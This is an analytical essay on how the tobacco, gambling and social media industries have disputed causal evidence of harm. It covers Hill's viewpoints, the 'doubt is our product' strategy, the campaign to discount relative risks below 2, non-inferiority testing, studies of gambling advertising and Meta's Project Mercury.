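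The proof doesn't rule out such a gene, but it turns a vague possibility into a specific claim about how common the gene is and how much it raises the risk, which Fisher's supporters could have tried to confirm. Cornfield and colleagues observed that nobody had found or even suggested a factor that met the requirement. The gene would also have to be rarer among doctors the longer ago they had quit smoking, since quitting doesn't change anyone's genes. Later studies of twins and of people's genes found genetic differences too small to explain the correlation, according to the statistics blog StatsChat (2013).

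The same inequality rules out far fewer confounders when the relative risk is small. A hidden factor only 1.2 times as common among exposed people could explain a relative risk of 1.2, if it had a strong enough effect on the disease. The tobacco companies later had good reason to stress this weakness.

### Judging causation without a trial

Burney's successor as Surgeon General, Luther Terry, appointed a committee to review the evidence in 1962. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, was among the organisations that could veto proposed members, and Terry's office excluded anyone who had taken a public position on the question. In the foreword to the committee's report, the Public Health Service (1964) described its task as determining "as precisely as possible, the direction of scientific evidence" and acting on it, without promising to wait for certainty.

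The committee held that statistics alone could not prove causation, and that calling a correlation causal was a matter of judgement. It based that judgement on whether the correlation was consistent, strong and specific to the disease, whether the exposure came first, and whether a causal explanation fitted other known facts. It concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and that the less extensive evidence on women pointed in the same direction.

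Austin Bradford Hill, Doll's co-author, expanded this approach to nine viewpoints in his lecture *The Environment and Disease: Association or Causation?* (1965). Applied to smoking and lung cancer, they look like this:

| Viewpoint | Question | Evidence on smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How large is the relative risk? | About 7 to 24 among British doctors |
| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | Case-control and cohort studies in Britain and the US did |
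| Specificity | Is the exposure linked to one disease in particular? | Only partly, since smoking is linked to many diseases |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Patients smoked before they had symptoms |
| Gradient | Does more exposure bring more disease? | The death rate rose with the number of cigarettes |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable biological mechanism? | Tobacco tar caused tumours in mice |
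| Coherence | Does it fit other known facts? | Lung cancer rose after cigarette smoking spread |
| Experiment | Does removing the exposure help? | Doctors who quit had less cancer, though nobody assigned them to quit |
| Analogy | Do similar exposures have similar effects? | Soot gave chimney sweeps cancer |

Hill wrote that none of his nine viewpoints for judging causation could give indisputable proof and that none was indispensable, so the evidence need not satisfy all nine to conclude that a product causes harm. He meant them to help people decide whether any other explanation was as likely as cause and effect. Someone who rejects the causal explanation therefore has to offer another that is at least as likely.

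Hill also pointed out that all scientific work is incomplete, and that this does not give anyone "a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have". But he thought some actions required more evidence than others. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence and replace an industrial oil on fair evidence, but wanted "very strong evidence" before making people give up cigarettes they enjoy. He was open about setting this higher standard for smoking and explained why.

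### Keeping proof out of reach

Researchers can investigate whether something causes cancer in people through observational studies, animal experiments, or randomised trials. Tobacco companies dismissed the observational studies as mere statistics and the animal experiments as inconclusive for humans. That left only randomised trials, and no one could assign teenagers to smoke for thirty years. Each objection identified a real limit of one method, but together they excluded all the evidence anyone could collect.

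The committee that the industry founded through the Frank Statement did not try to supply the missing evidence. Its scientific head, Clarence Little, wrote in 1957 that the industry would support research until "direct experimental evidence" had settled the charges. In a 1960 court case, he testified that the committee had done no studies of tobacco smoke because nobody had ever proved that smoke causes cancer. He had also refused to fund animal experiments, arguing that they were relevant only to animals.

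After 1964 the industry changed its wording but still demanded causal proof. The Tobacco Institute wrote in 1968 that no one had found scientific proof that smoking was a health hazard, and Philip Morris stated in a 1978 publication that "cigarettes have never been proven unsafe". In 1990 R. J. Reynolds told a school principal that scientists did not know the causes of the diseases linked to smoking. In 1998 one of the company's scientists testified that nobody had scientifically established that smoking "by itself" causes disease.

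The Frank Statement had been about whether smoking was *one of* the causes of lung cancer. Whether smoking causes the disease by itself is a different question. A cause that works by itself would produce the disease without help from genes, age or other exposures, and hardly any cause of a chronic disease does that. Public health researchers use a more practical definition. *The Case Against the Cigarette*, for example, defines a cause by what would happen if someone removed it from the environment. On that definition, smoking can cause lung cancer even though most smokers never get it.

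*Causal thinking and causal language in epidemiology* argues that cigarette company lawyers denied there was definitive proof while knowing that nothing in the real world can be proved definitively. The companies' internal documents give more direct evidence of their intentions. SourceWatch, an online encyclopedia about lobbying, has an entry titled *Smoking and Health Proposal* that quotes a 1969 document from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. Its author wrote that "Doubt is our product" and that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. In a 1972 memo, also reproduced by SourceWatch, the Tobacco Institute's Fred Panzer described a "holding strategy" of nearly twenty years that meant "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

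The 1969 document also expressed hope that controversy would create a chance to present "the real facts about smoking and health", so its writer may have sincerely doubted the danger. Panzer's memo is harder to explain that way, because he listed calls for more objective research as part of the strategy, alongside creating doubt. That points to a deliberate tactic rather than motivated reasoning.

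### Discounting relative risks below 2

In the 1990s the dispute moved to second-hand smoke. The EPA concluded in 1992 that it causes lung cancer, with a relative risk of 1.19 for non-smokers who lived with smokers. This association was far weaker than the one between smoking and lung cancer, so the companies had much better grounds for doubt.

Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz, of the University of California, San Francisco, used Philip Morris's internal documents to study how the company responded. UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001) summarises their findings. Philip Morris hired public relations firms to help form The Advancement for Sound Science Coalition, which was meant to look like an independent movement of scientists and policymakers. The coalition called for "sound science" and attacked studies it considered "junk science".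 Philip Morris also took up Good Epidemiology Practices, a set of standards first proposed by chemical manufacturers, and added a minimum size for any risk that regulators should recognise. Between 1994 and 2000, the company was connected to seminars on these standards in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China. It particularly wanted to undermine a large European study of second-hand smoke by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC).

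Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, report that the campaign wanted regulators to reject relative risks below 2. Second-hand smoke raises the risk of lung cancer by a factor of about 1.2 and of heart disease by about 1.3, so the rule would have excluded both, however many studies agreed. (Some courts use a relative risk of 2 for a different purpose, to decide whether a product probably caused one person's illness.)

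Philip Morris argued publicly for the rule in European newspapers. In *Ma ci fa tutto male?* (1996), Italian for "But is everything bad for us?", its European arm listed relative risks that researchers had reported for everyday habits. It listed a relative risk of lung cancer of 1.19 for second-hand smoke and 1.62 for drinking one or two glasses of whole milk a day, and a relative risk of heart disease of 1.49 for eating a biscuit a day. The company argued that since nobody was campaigning against biscuits, there was no sound reason to campaign against second-hand smoke. It quoted the US National Cancer Institute as calling relative risks below 2 small and usually hard to interpret.

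That warning is fair, and Cornfield's inequality explains why. Chance, bias or a modest confounder can easily produce a relative risk of 1.19 in a single study. But when a result is hard to interpret, regulators should look at more evidence, and under the rule they would have stopped looking. The company cited one study for biscuits, but the EPA had combined many studies of second-hand smoke. Researchers also already knew that inhaling tobacco smoke causes lung cancer, and they had measured non-smokers' exposure to it. By 1984 the U.S. Surgeon General could review substantial data on non-smokers' levels of cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine.

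Size alone is also a poor basis for judging large relative risks. The highest relative risk in the advertisement was 6.14, for lung cancer in people with a diet very rich in saturated fat. Anyone judging by size alone would give that single result more weight than all the research on second-hand smoke.

Explaining even a small relative risk can require a fairly strong confounder. Suppose some habit doubles the risk of heart disease, and 20% of people who don't breathe second-hand smoke have the habit. For the habit to explain a relative risk of 1.3 among people who do breathe the smoke, 56% of them would need to have it. Researchers could look for a difference that large.

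A fair version of the rule would also apply to benefits. Regulators would then have to ignore any observational finding that a product reduces a risk by less than half, which would exclude many of the benefits that companies advertise.

Legg and colleagues place the campaign in a wider pattern. They reviewed 68 publications on how industries influence science and found similar methods in eight sectors, including tobacco, alcohol, gambling, pharmaceuticals and fossil fuels. Their Science for Profit typology groups 64 specific tactics under five strategies:

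- influencing which studies researchers do and publish
- influencing how people interpret the results
- spreading favourable messages through seemingly independent voices
- changing the rules by which policymakers use evidence
- making the industry and its research look trustworthy

A company follows the second strategy when it uses the threshold of 2 to criticise studies, and the fourth when it asks regulators to adopt that threshold. The typology is useful for recognising tactics, but it can't show how often companies use them, because Legg and colleagues deliberately looked for publications about corporate influence. They did not study whether campaigners use the same tactics.

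### Small risks and many deaths

An exposure with a small relative risk can cause many deaths if it is widespread and the disease is common. The number of extra deaths equals the number of exposed people × the death rate without exposure × (relative risk − 1). The table compares second-hand smoke with a rare but much more potent workplace chemical, using invented round numbers for exposure and death rates.

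| | People exposed | Yearly deaths per 100,000 without exposure | Relative risk | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-hand smoke, heart disease | 30 million | 200 | 1.3 | 18,000 |
| Second-hand smoke, lung cancer | 30 million | 10 | 1.2 | 600 |
| Workplace chemical, one cancer | 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A regulator who ignored relative risks below 2 would act on the 9 deaths and disregard the 18,600. The chemical is still the greater danger to each worker, adding 90 deaths per 100,000 people a year compared with 62 for second-hand smoke. The calculation also assumes that the relative risks are causal. If confounding explains them, second-hand smoke causes no extra deaths. The calculation shows why regulators should want to know whether a small relative risk is real, but it is not evidence that the risk is real.

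### Did anti-tobacco campaigners bend the standards too?

Some researchers accused the other side of holding evidence to unequal standards. Critics of the EPA's 1992 report on second-hand smoke had one good procedural complaint, which was that the agency had used a significance threshold of 10%, although its earlier risk assessments had used 5%. The agency's defenders replied that nobody expected smoke to prevent cancer, so it was reasonable to test only for harm. Testing only for harm is legitimate, but an agency that switches to it for a contested product should expect suspicion. The Cato Institute's *Smoke and Mirrors* asked for "the highest quality of data that science has to offer". That standard is fair only if it is also applied to claims that second-hand smoke is harmless.

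In *Warning*, Phillips (2007), whose research had some funding from the smokeless tobacco industry, argued that anti-tobacco activists attacked researchers personally instead of answering their results. As an example of exaggeration, he cited the claim that second-hand smoke in public places causes 10%, 40% or even 60% of all heart attacks. His journal had invited papers about political threats to epidemiology, expecting stories about industry and government, but the only new stories it received were about anti-tobacco activists.

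He was right about the higher figures. If second-hand smoke multiplies the risk of a heart attack by 1.3, the usual relative risk, it would account for only 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or 23%, of heart attacks even if everyone were exposed, so the claims of 40% and 60% would be too high. His other evidence is weaker. A handful of submissions to one journal can't show which side distorts science more often. He also described the cigarette industry's misdeeds as thirty or forty years old, although Philip Morris's seminars had continued until 2000.

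His journal published a paper by James Enstrom, who had co-written a 2003 study of Californians that found no significant link between second-hand smoke and deaths from tobacco-related diseases. The American Cancer Society had started the study in 1959, and a research centre funded mainly by tobacco companies paid for the final follow-up and analysis. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research* (2007), Enstrom complained that the society and Glantz had attacked the study before they could read the full version, and that only about 3% of the more than 150 online responses referred to its data. He also objected that the Surgeon General's 2006 report on second-hand smoke had left the study out. These complaints are fair if his account is right.

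The Cancer Society's one substantive criticism was that the study classified people by whether their spouse smoked, when smoke was so common in 1959 that virtually everyone breathed it. If so, the study compared exposed people with other exposed people. Enstrom answered with a 1999 survey of people who had never smoked and whose spouses had never smoked. In that supposedly unexposed group, 43.5% of the men and 61.7% of the women reported no regular exposure to other people's smoke.

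These figures count against the society's claim of "virtually everyone", but they also show that its criticism mattered. Fewer than half of the men and fewer than two-thirds of the women in the comparison group reported being free of regular exposure. If the true relative risk were 1.3 and 40% of the comparison group had in fact been exposed, the study would tend to find a relative risk of only about 1.16, which is much harder to distinguish from no effect.

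## Reading a study that found nothing as evidence of safety

In the summer of 1986, the tobacco industry in Britain and Australia publicised a study that appeared to show that second-hand smoke did not cause lung cancer. P. N. Lee and two colleagues had estimated a relative risk of about 1.1 for non-smokers married to smokers. But Peto and Doll pointed out in *Passive smoking* (1986) that the estimate came from only 47 married non-smokers with lung cancer. Its confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 2.4, so the data were compatible with anything from a halving of the risk to more than a doubling.

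The Times reported the study on 20 June under the headline "passive smoking: no significant danger", and said it had involved over 12,000 people. Three days later the industry-funded Tobacco Advisory Council sent the article to every Member of Parliament. In July a parliamentary motion cited the still unpublished study as concluding that second-hand smoke brought "no significant increase in risk of lung cancer". It called on the health minister to withdraw money from a public campaign about passive smoking. The Tobacco Institute of Australia put a similar statement in press advertisements. The motion and the advertisements both attributed this conclusion to the Institute of Cancer Research, which had not authorised either.

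The Council had also paid for the study, but Peto and Doll thought its agreement with the Institute protected the scientists' impartiality well enough. Much of the trouble that followed came from the word "significant". Most newspaper readers would take "no significant increase" to mean that any increase is too small to matter, not that the study was a null result.

Peto and Doll judged that the published studies were all consistent with an increase in risk of about 20% to 50%, and that whole range lies inside the interval from 0.5 to 2.4. Lee's own paper pooled the published studies and estimated an increase of about 30%. If the interval is the usual 95% one, a study this imprecise would miss a real increase of 30% about nine times in ten. It would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the risk tripled.

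Peto and Doll called the evidence against second-hand smoke equivocal, because some of the supposed non-smokers might have smoked, which would exaggerate the risk, and because almost everyone breathes some smoke, which would hide it. But when Lee defended his reading of the evidence, they objected in *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply* (1986) that he had consistently picked the figures that made the risk look smallest. For example, he had quoted a relative risk of 0.8 from one analysis in his paper, although another analysis, based on patients whose spouses had been interviewed, gave 1.3.

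They also calculated that a relative risk of 1.2 would add about 1 in 1,000 to a non-smoker's lifetime risk of lung cancer. They estimated that this added risk is more than 100 times the risk from spending 20 years in a building that contains asbestos. Anyone who wants to call second-hand smoke safe therefore has to rule out an increase considerably smaller than 20%.

### What a study has to exclude

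Researchers can test for safety directly with a non-inferiority test. They choose a margin, the largest increase in risk they would tolerate, and start by assuming that the product raises the risk by at least that much. The product passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase lies below the margin. An equivalence test also requires the interval to lie above a lower margin, so researchers use it to show that two treatments have nearly the same effect.

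The 1986 study does not meet a margin of 1.2, because its interval extends to 2.4. Even if Lee and his colleagues had observed a relative risk of 1.0, they would have needed about 870 patients and a proportionally larger comparison group to bring the top of the interval below 1.2.

Under the conventional test, a company that hopes for a null result benefits from a small study, because small studies rarely find anything significant. A non-inferiority test gives the company a reason to pay for a bigger study, because a small one will usually fail to show safety.

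A company could still cheat by choosing a generous margin after seeing the data, so researchers should state and justify the margin in advance. Poor measurement is harder to spot. If many people in the "unexposed" group were in fact exposed, as in the Californian study that Enstrom defended, a harmful product can appear safe however large the sample. Researchers can check whether the same data reveal a harm that everyone already accepts. For instance, a study of second-hand smoke that failed to find more lung cancer among smokers would be a poor guide to the risk for non-smokers.

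### Harms too rare to appear in a trial

Trials that find no harm are especially weak evidence of safety when the harm is rare. Suppose a product seriously harms 1 user in 10,000, and this harm never happens to non-users. Each user has a 0.9999 chance of avoiding it, so a trial of 1,000 users has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of finding no harm, which the company could then truthfully report.

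To find what such a trial does exclude, look for the rate r at which it would have had only a 5% chance of seeing no cases:

(1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

The answer is about 3 in 1,000. A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of people in the trial.

| Users in the trial | Chance of seeing no case if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Highest rate compatible with seeing no case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 3 in 1,000 |
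| 10,000 | 37% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | less than 0.01% | 3 in 100,000 |

If 10 million people then use the product, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would harm 1,000 of them. A rate of 3 in 1,000, which the smallest trial can't exclude, would harm 30,000. Critics shouldn't quote 30,000 as a forecast, because it assumes the highest rate compatible with the data, and a trial with no cases is no evidence that the true rate is close to that.

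Most harms also happen to people who don't use the product, which makes the product's effect much harder to detect. If 1 in 10,000 people suffer the harm anyway and the product doubles that rate, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For rare harms, a case-control study like Doll and Hill's is usually more practical.

### Gambling advertising: from "little evidence" to "no harm"

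The wording has changed in a similar way in British arguments about gambling advertising. In its 2023 White Paper, the government accepted that the limited good evidence linked exposure to adverts with gambling, but found "little evidence of a causal link with gambling harms". Grainne Hurst, chief executive of the Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's main trade body, read out this passage in evidence for the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Social and economic impact of the gambling industry* (2026).

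Her predecessor, Michael Dugher, had made a stronger claim in July 2023, when he told a parliamentary committee that the government, "having reviewed all of the evidence, found no evidence", according to The Independent's *MPs told ‘no evidence’ of link between sports advertising and problem gambling*. Saying "no" instead of "little" leaves out whatever weak evidence existed. The full title of Dugher's article *Advertising may be annoying* claims that "all the evidence shows gambling advertising does not equal harm". This treats a lack of evidence as a finding of safety, just as the tobacco industry had done with 47 lung cancer patients.

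*'No evidence of harm' implies no evidence of safety*, Newall and colleagues' reply to the minister who used the "little evidence" line that September, attributes the gap in the research to the difficulty of studying advertising. A laboratory experiment can't recreate people's daily exposure to gambling adverts, and most researchers lack access to the betting companies' records, which they would need to follow customers over time. Surveys have linked seeing more adverts with gambling more, especially among people with gambling disorders. But keen gamblers may notice more adverts, and companies may target them with more, so their gambling could explain why they see more adverts.

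Nobody in this dispute has stated how large an effect of advertising would be tolerable. Suppose a regulator considered adverts safe enough if they raised the number of problem gamblers by less than a tenth. By the industry's preferred estimate, about 350,000 adults in Britain are problem gamblers, so a tenth would be 35,000 people. If about 0.7% of adults are problem gamblers and adverts have no effect, researchers would need roughly 220,000 adults exposed to adverts and another 220,000 not exposed to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase that large. The Gambling Commission, the regulator, surveys about 20,000 people a year. Existing research could therefore have missed an effect on tens of thousands of people.

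### A natural experiment during the World Cup

The best causal evidence so far comes from a natural experiment, in which circumstances, rather than a researcher, divide people or events almost at random. During the 2022 men's football World Cup, two British channels shared the live matches. ITV shows gambling adverts, while the BBC shows no commercial adverts. Viewers couldn't choose which channel showed a given match, so they couldn't choose whether it came with gambling adverts.

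McGrane, Pryce and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of television advertising on gambling behaviour*, asked 365 men in England to report their football bets every day during the 48-match group stage. The men were aged 18 to 45 and bet about ten times a week on average. ITV showed four to six gambling adverts per match, mostly in the build-up. The men placed 16% more bets around ITV matches than around BBC matches (confidence interval 7% to 25%) when the researchers counted bets from an hour either side of the game, and 24% more (confidence interval 7% to 43%) when they narrowed this to ten minutes.

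Matches on the two channels were similar in length, popularity and how evenly matched the teams were. The BBC also had two of England's three group matches, which attract more betting, so if anything the split would have raised betting on the BBC's matches. However, the adverts varied between matches rather than between men. If one dramatic match prompted everyone to bet more, the study's 16,000 or so observations would contain less information than the same number of independent ones, and the true intervals could be wider. The men also reported their own bets, which the researchers couldn't verify.

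The study helps answer the industry's argument that adverts only move customers from one company to another, because the researchers counted bets with every company. McGrane says in the University of Sheffield's *Research raises concerns over gambling advertising ahead of 2026 World Cup* that the adverts increase "the overall amount of gambling taking place". The evidence for that claim is weaker, because the researchers compared each man's bets on ITV matches with his bets on BBC matches. If the adverts led him to bet on tonight's ITV match instead of tomorrow's BBC match, they would produce the same gap without increasing his total gambling.

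The university also announced that the men were "22 to 33 per cent more likely to place a bet" during matches with adverts, and SBC News' *Academic study piles more pressure on UK betting’s advertising practices* (2026) repeated the figures. These percentages are increases in the odds of betting, not in the probability. If a man has a 50% chance of betting, raising his odds by 33% gives him a 57% chance, which makes him only 14% more likely to bet. The paper's estimates of the change in probability range from 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points, and the lowest is not statistically significant at the usual level. Researchers should describe their results as accurately as they ask the industry to describe evidence.

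Above all, the study measured betting, not harm. McGrane and her colleagues argue, citing a supporting review, that harm rises when a population gambles more. That inference is reasonable, but it is the one the government disputed, having already accepted in 2023 that advertising and participation were linked. In June 2026 the gambling minister, Fiona Twycross, told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that it was still hard to establish a clear causal link between advertising and harm. She added that her department would have a researcher, funded by a new levy on the industry, study the question.

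In the same session, the Gambling Commission's acting chief executive, Sarah Gardner, said that the regulator had not waited for perfect evidence before acting to protect children and vulnerable people. In *Gambling Harm—Time for Action* (2026), published in September, the House of Lords Liaison Committee went much further and recommended a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising. The government rejected the ban in November (Tupikova, 2026, *UK Government Rejects Lords Call for a Gambling Ad Ban*).

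Supporters of restrictions often argue that ministers are asking for the impossible. The Labour MP Alex Ballinger said in an April 2026 debate that the demand for ever more evidence "sets an impossible standard" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The World Cup study suggests that this is at least partly wrong, because it provides much better evidence than surveys of people who remember seeing adverts. A similar study could ask people about debts and loss of control, or use companies' records to measure people's losses, although it would need far more people because serious harm is less common than betting. Ballinger relied partly on conversations with people who had suffered from gambling, which can reveal a harm worth studying but can't show how common it is.

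### The evidence for the industry's own protections

Gambling companies have accepted much weaker evidence for the measures they offer as protection. In 2014 four leading British companies published a letter to the public with promises including giving 20% of their shop-window advertising to responsible gambling messages. They also created the Senet Group, which ran a campaign with the slogan "When the Fun Stops, Stop". In *Learning from A Frank Statement*, van Schalkwyk, Hawkins and colleagues write that the group made unfounded claims about the campaign's evidence and impact, including in its responses to government consultations. They compare the 2014 letter with the tobacco industry's 1954 advertisement, because in both cases companies responded to public alarm by promising to fund research and protect the public.

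The similarity in wording doesn't prove that the gambling companies had the same intentions. But a company that offers a slogan as protection is claiming that the slogan causes people to gamble less harmfully. If companies require causal evidence that adverts do harm, they should require it for that claim too.

Newall and colleagues think the safer-gambling messages in adverts are unlikely to offset any harm the adverts cause. They cite an experiment on Flemish and Dutch messages and a randomised online experiment on another British slogan, "take time to think". The critics have to follow the same rule as the companies. An experiment that finds no significant benefit doesn't show that a message is useless, unless its confidence interval also excludes any benefit worth having. But a result like that does mean the companies can't cite the message as a proven safeguard.

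Some critics suspect that these messages do harm. GambleAware, a British charity, commissioned a randomised trial with 4,013 people to test safer-gambling campaigns by several companies, the Betting and Gaming Council and the charity itself. *GambleAware goes for concrete but lands on glass in latest industry critique* (SBC News, 2025) reports the charity's claim that the companies' adverts had the opposite of their intended effect. But GambleAware acknowledged a risk of bias because only 443 of the participants, about one in nine, had "meaningfully engaged". People choose whether to engage, so a comparison limited to those who did would lose the protection of random assignment. A trade body would be right to dismiss this result for that reason, but it would then have to hold its own campaigns to the same standard.

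The companies' voluntary "whistle-to-whistle" ban stops betting adverts during live sport before 9 pm, from five minutes before a match until five minutes after it. McGrane, Pryce and colleagues (2024), in *How did the 'whistle-to-whistle' ban affect gambling advertising on TV?*, compared 468 live football matches shown before the ban with 581 shown after it, and found fewer gambling adverts after the ban. Hurst told the Lords that she was proud of the ban because it had cut children's exposure by 97%. When a committee member pressed her, she said the figure covers only the restricted periods, not all the advertising that children see around sport.

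Even a 97% cut in total exposure to adverts would not be evidence about harm. If exposure doesn't harm anyone, reducing it protects nobody. The industry can coherently defend the ban as a precaution or as a response to public concern, which is how Dugher explained the Premier League's decision to remove betting sponsors from the front of shirts. But it can't consistently present lower exposure as a benefit to children while maintaining that exposure is no evidence of harm.

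### The industry's case

The industry's main argument is that advertising mostly helps companies compete for people who already gamble. Vaughan Lewis, a consultant to the Betting and Gaming Council, told the Lords that the British market had shrunk by 7% in real terms over ten years and spending per adult had fallen by 15%. These figures are a good reason to doubt that adverts have caused a boom in gambling. But spending might have fallen further without adverts, and Lewis himself said their purposes include winning new customers and bringing back former ones. Some former customers will have stopped because they were losing too much.

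Dan Waugh, an industry analyst who used to work for a casino and bingo company, pointed out that betting sponsorship on football shirts grew considerably between 2011 and about 2024, while the share of children who had gambled in the past week fell by about two-thirds. This counts against sponsorship having a large effect on children's gambling, but it is a correlation between two national trends and cannot show what children would have done without the sponsorship. If children's gambling had risen instead and campaigners had cited that as proof of harm, the industry would have been right to object.

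Hurst and Lewis also warned that restrictions on licensed companies could push gamblers towards illegal sites, which have no age checks or limits on stakes. Hurst estimated that illegal operators spend £800 million to £900 million a year on advertising in Britain, compared with about £1.1 billion by licensed ones. The objection is serious, because a ban that drove people to those sites could increase harm, but it too is a causal claim. Lewis pointed out that three of Italy's top football clubs still have gambling sponsors despite a complete ban on gambling advertising. That shows how hard a ban is to enforce, but not that it makes people gamble illegally.

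Dugher argued that gambling resembles alcohol, which most people enjoy safely, more than tobacco, which generally harms its users. That could justify requiring strong evidence before restricting adverts, but it is not evidence about whether the adverts cause harm.

The gambling industry's strongest arguments are its criticisms of its opponents' statistics. *Supplementary Written Evidence from Dan Waugh, Partner at Regulus Partners* rebuts the claim that 5% of customers, those with a gambling problem or at risk of one, generate 60% of the industry's profits. The 60% figure came from a study of online gamblers that measured how much people staked, not what companies earned, and had deliberately recruited extra problem gamblers. The 5% was the share of such people in the whole population, including everyone who never gambles. Among online gamblers the share was 26%, so the claim wrongly combined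 a figure for online gamblers with one for the whole population.

Waugh also criticises the claim that 10% of British suicides are related to gambling. The figure comes from a Hong Kong study that found evidence of gambling disorder in 17 of 150 suicides, when problem gambling was about seven times as common there as in Britain. He notes that an estimate of 80,000 British children harmed by gambling rests on 25 children in a school survey, one of whom reported an implausible range of gambling in one week, including casino games in a licensed casino. Campaigners who rely on such figures hold evidence of harm to a lower standard than they would accept for evidence of safety.

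Waugh did concede one harm, telling the Lords it was fairly widely accepted that adverts can cause problems for people trying to gamble less or stop. He preferred technology that screens out gambling adverts for those who want it to a ban. This position is more specific and honest than "no evidence", and researchers could test it. More than half a million people have signed up to GamStop, the national scheme that bars them from licensed gambling sites. A trial could give half of a group of volunteers software that blocks gambling adverts and compare relapse rates between the halves.

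## Controlling what is studied and published: social media

Only the company that runs a social network can see what each user saw and did, whereas anyone with a television can count gambling adverts. Cigarette companies had to commission research to learn about the harm their product caused, but a social media company routinely collects data on its users, so its staff may come across signs of harm during their ordinary work. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) compare this situation to a world in which only oil and gas companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had convincing legal reasons to keep it private.

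### Access to the records

In the mid-2010s, most social media companies gave researchers extensive data through an API, which lets outside software request records automatically. They cut this access back after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. The scandal gave the companies a real privacy reason for caution, but as Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out, Facebook cited privacy when it restricted researchers' access while it gave private companies less restricted data for free.

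Researchers' access to platform data has shrunk further since then. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers relied on, and X, formerly Twitter, ended affordable access for academics. X told some researchers to delete the data they already held or pay $42,000 a month. Researchers can still collect public posts with their own software, but X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, after it used data collected this way to report a rise in hate speech.

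When a company does share data, outsiders often cannot check it independently. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for their data. They had produced several papers before anyone discovered that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that Meta omitted them deliberately. Companies also typically require researchers to delete any post that the platform has removed, so the researchers' data will understate how much harmful content was on the platform.

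In *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg* (2024), his written statement to the Senate, Meta's chief executive cited a partnership with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, as an example of sharing data. The partnership gives four selected labs data about teenage users, but the labs can't ask which posts those teenagers saw or shared. Meta's own researchers, who could study this, found that eating-disorder-related content made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. That doesn't show that the posts caused the problems, since worried teenagers may seek them out. The four labs can't check for the correlation or test which came first.

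### Proof of harm and proof of value

Zuckerberg's claim in 2024 that science had not shown a causal link was about the published research. He stood by it when he testified in a Los Angeles trial in February 2026, according to Education Week's *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026). The jury later found Meta and YouTube liable, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026). In a deposition for a separate trial in New Mexico, covered by Fortune (2026), he reasonably objected that the anecdotes people cited had not convinced him that there was clear evidence of harm.

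Zuckerberg demanded less evidence of value than of harm. In Los Angeles he defended the "basic assumption" that people will use something more if it is valuable to them. When the opposing lawyer asked whether people also use something more if it is addictive, he replied that he didn't think that applied. But heavy use could indicate either value or addiction, so someone who wants causal proof of harm should want evidence that distinguishes them.

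Zuckerberg's position on Instagram's beauty filters was easier to defend. All 18 outside experts whom Meta consulted had raised concerns, but he said there was too little evidence of harm and that he sets a "high bar" for blocking tools people use to express themselves. Expert concern is not causal evidence, and he gave a reason for his standard that others can dispute, for example by asking how much expression a teenager loses without a filter that imitates plastic surgery.

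### Project Mercury

Meta had run its own experiment, which was not part of the published research that Zuckerberg referred to. In 2020 its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effects of deactivating Facebook, in a project code-named Mercury. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports on a court filing in which school districts suing Meta and other platforms described the project. According to internal documents quoted there, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

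The filing alleges that Meta then cancelled further work, published nothing, and said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. One staff researcher disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another worried that staying silent would resemble the tobacco industry knowing that cigarettes were bad and keeping that to itself.

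Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the study's method was flawed. People who expect a break from Facebook to help them may report feeling better for that reason alone. Stone said in a statement quoted by Legal Reader that Mercury was a pilot to test whether a better design could overcome these expectation effects, and that it ended because the design failed. Morris, in *Allegations against Meta*, reports that Stone summed up the result as showing that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it, which in his view "doesn't show anything about the actual effect of using the platform".

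Participants' expectations are a serious problem, because researchers can't give anyone a placebo break from Facebook. But Stone's summary would also be true if Facebook were harmful. People it made miserable would have good reason to believe it was bad for them, and they would feel better without it. The result is some evidence of harm, though not proof.

Stone's account of why the project ended would be easy to check if Meta released the original plan. If Meta specified in the plan what the pilot had to show before the next stage, and the pilot fell short, the company had a sound reason to stop. If Meta chose that reason only after seeing the results, critics could fairly ask whether it would also have abandoned a pilot in which people felt worse without Facebook.

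The filing is one side's account. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose the quotations, which give the direction of the effects but not their size. In November 2025 Meta was asking the court to strike the underlying documents. The plaintiffs also say Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products were harmful to teenage girls. Mercury is weak evidence that that statement was false, because a one-week break from Facebook reveals little about how years of Instagram use affect a 14-year-old. The stronger complaint is that Meta asked the public to judge its products by the scientific literature while keeping a relevant result out of it.

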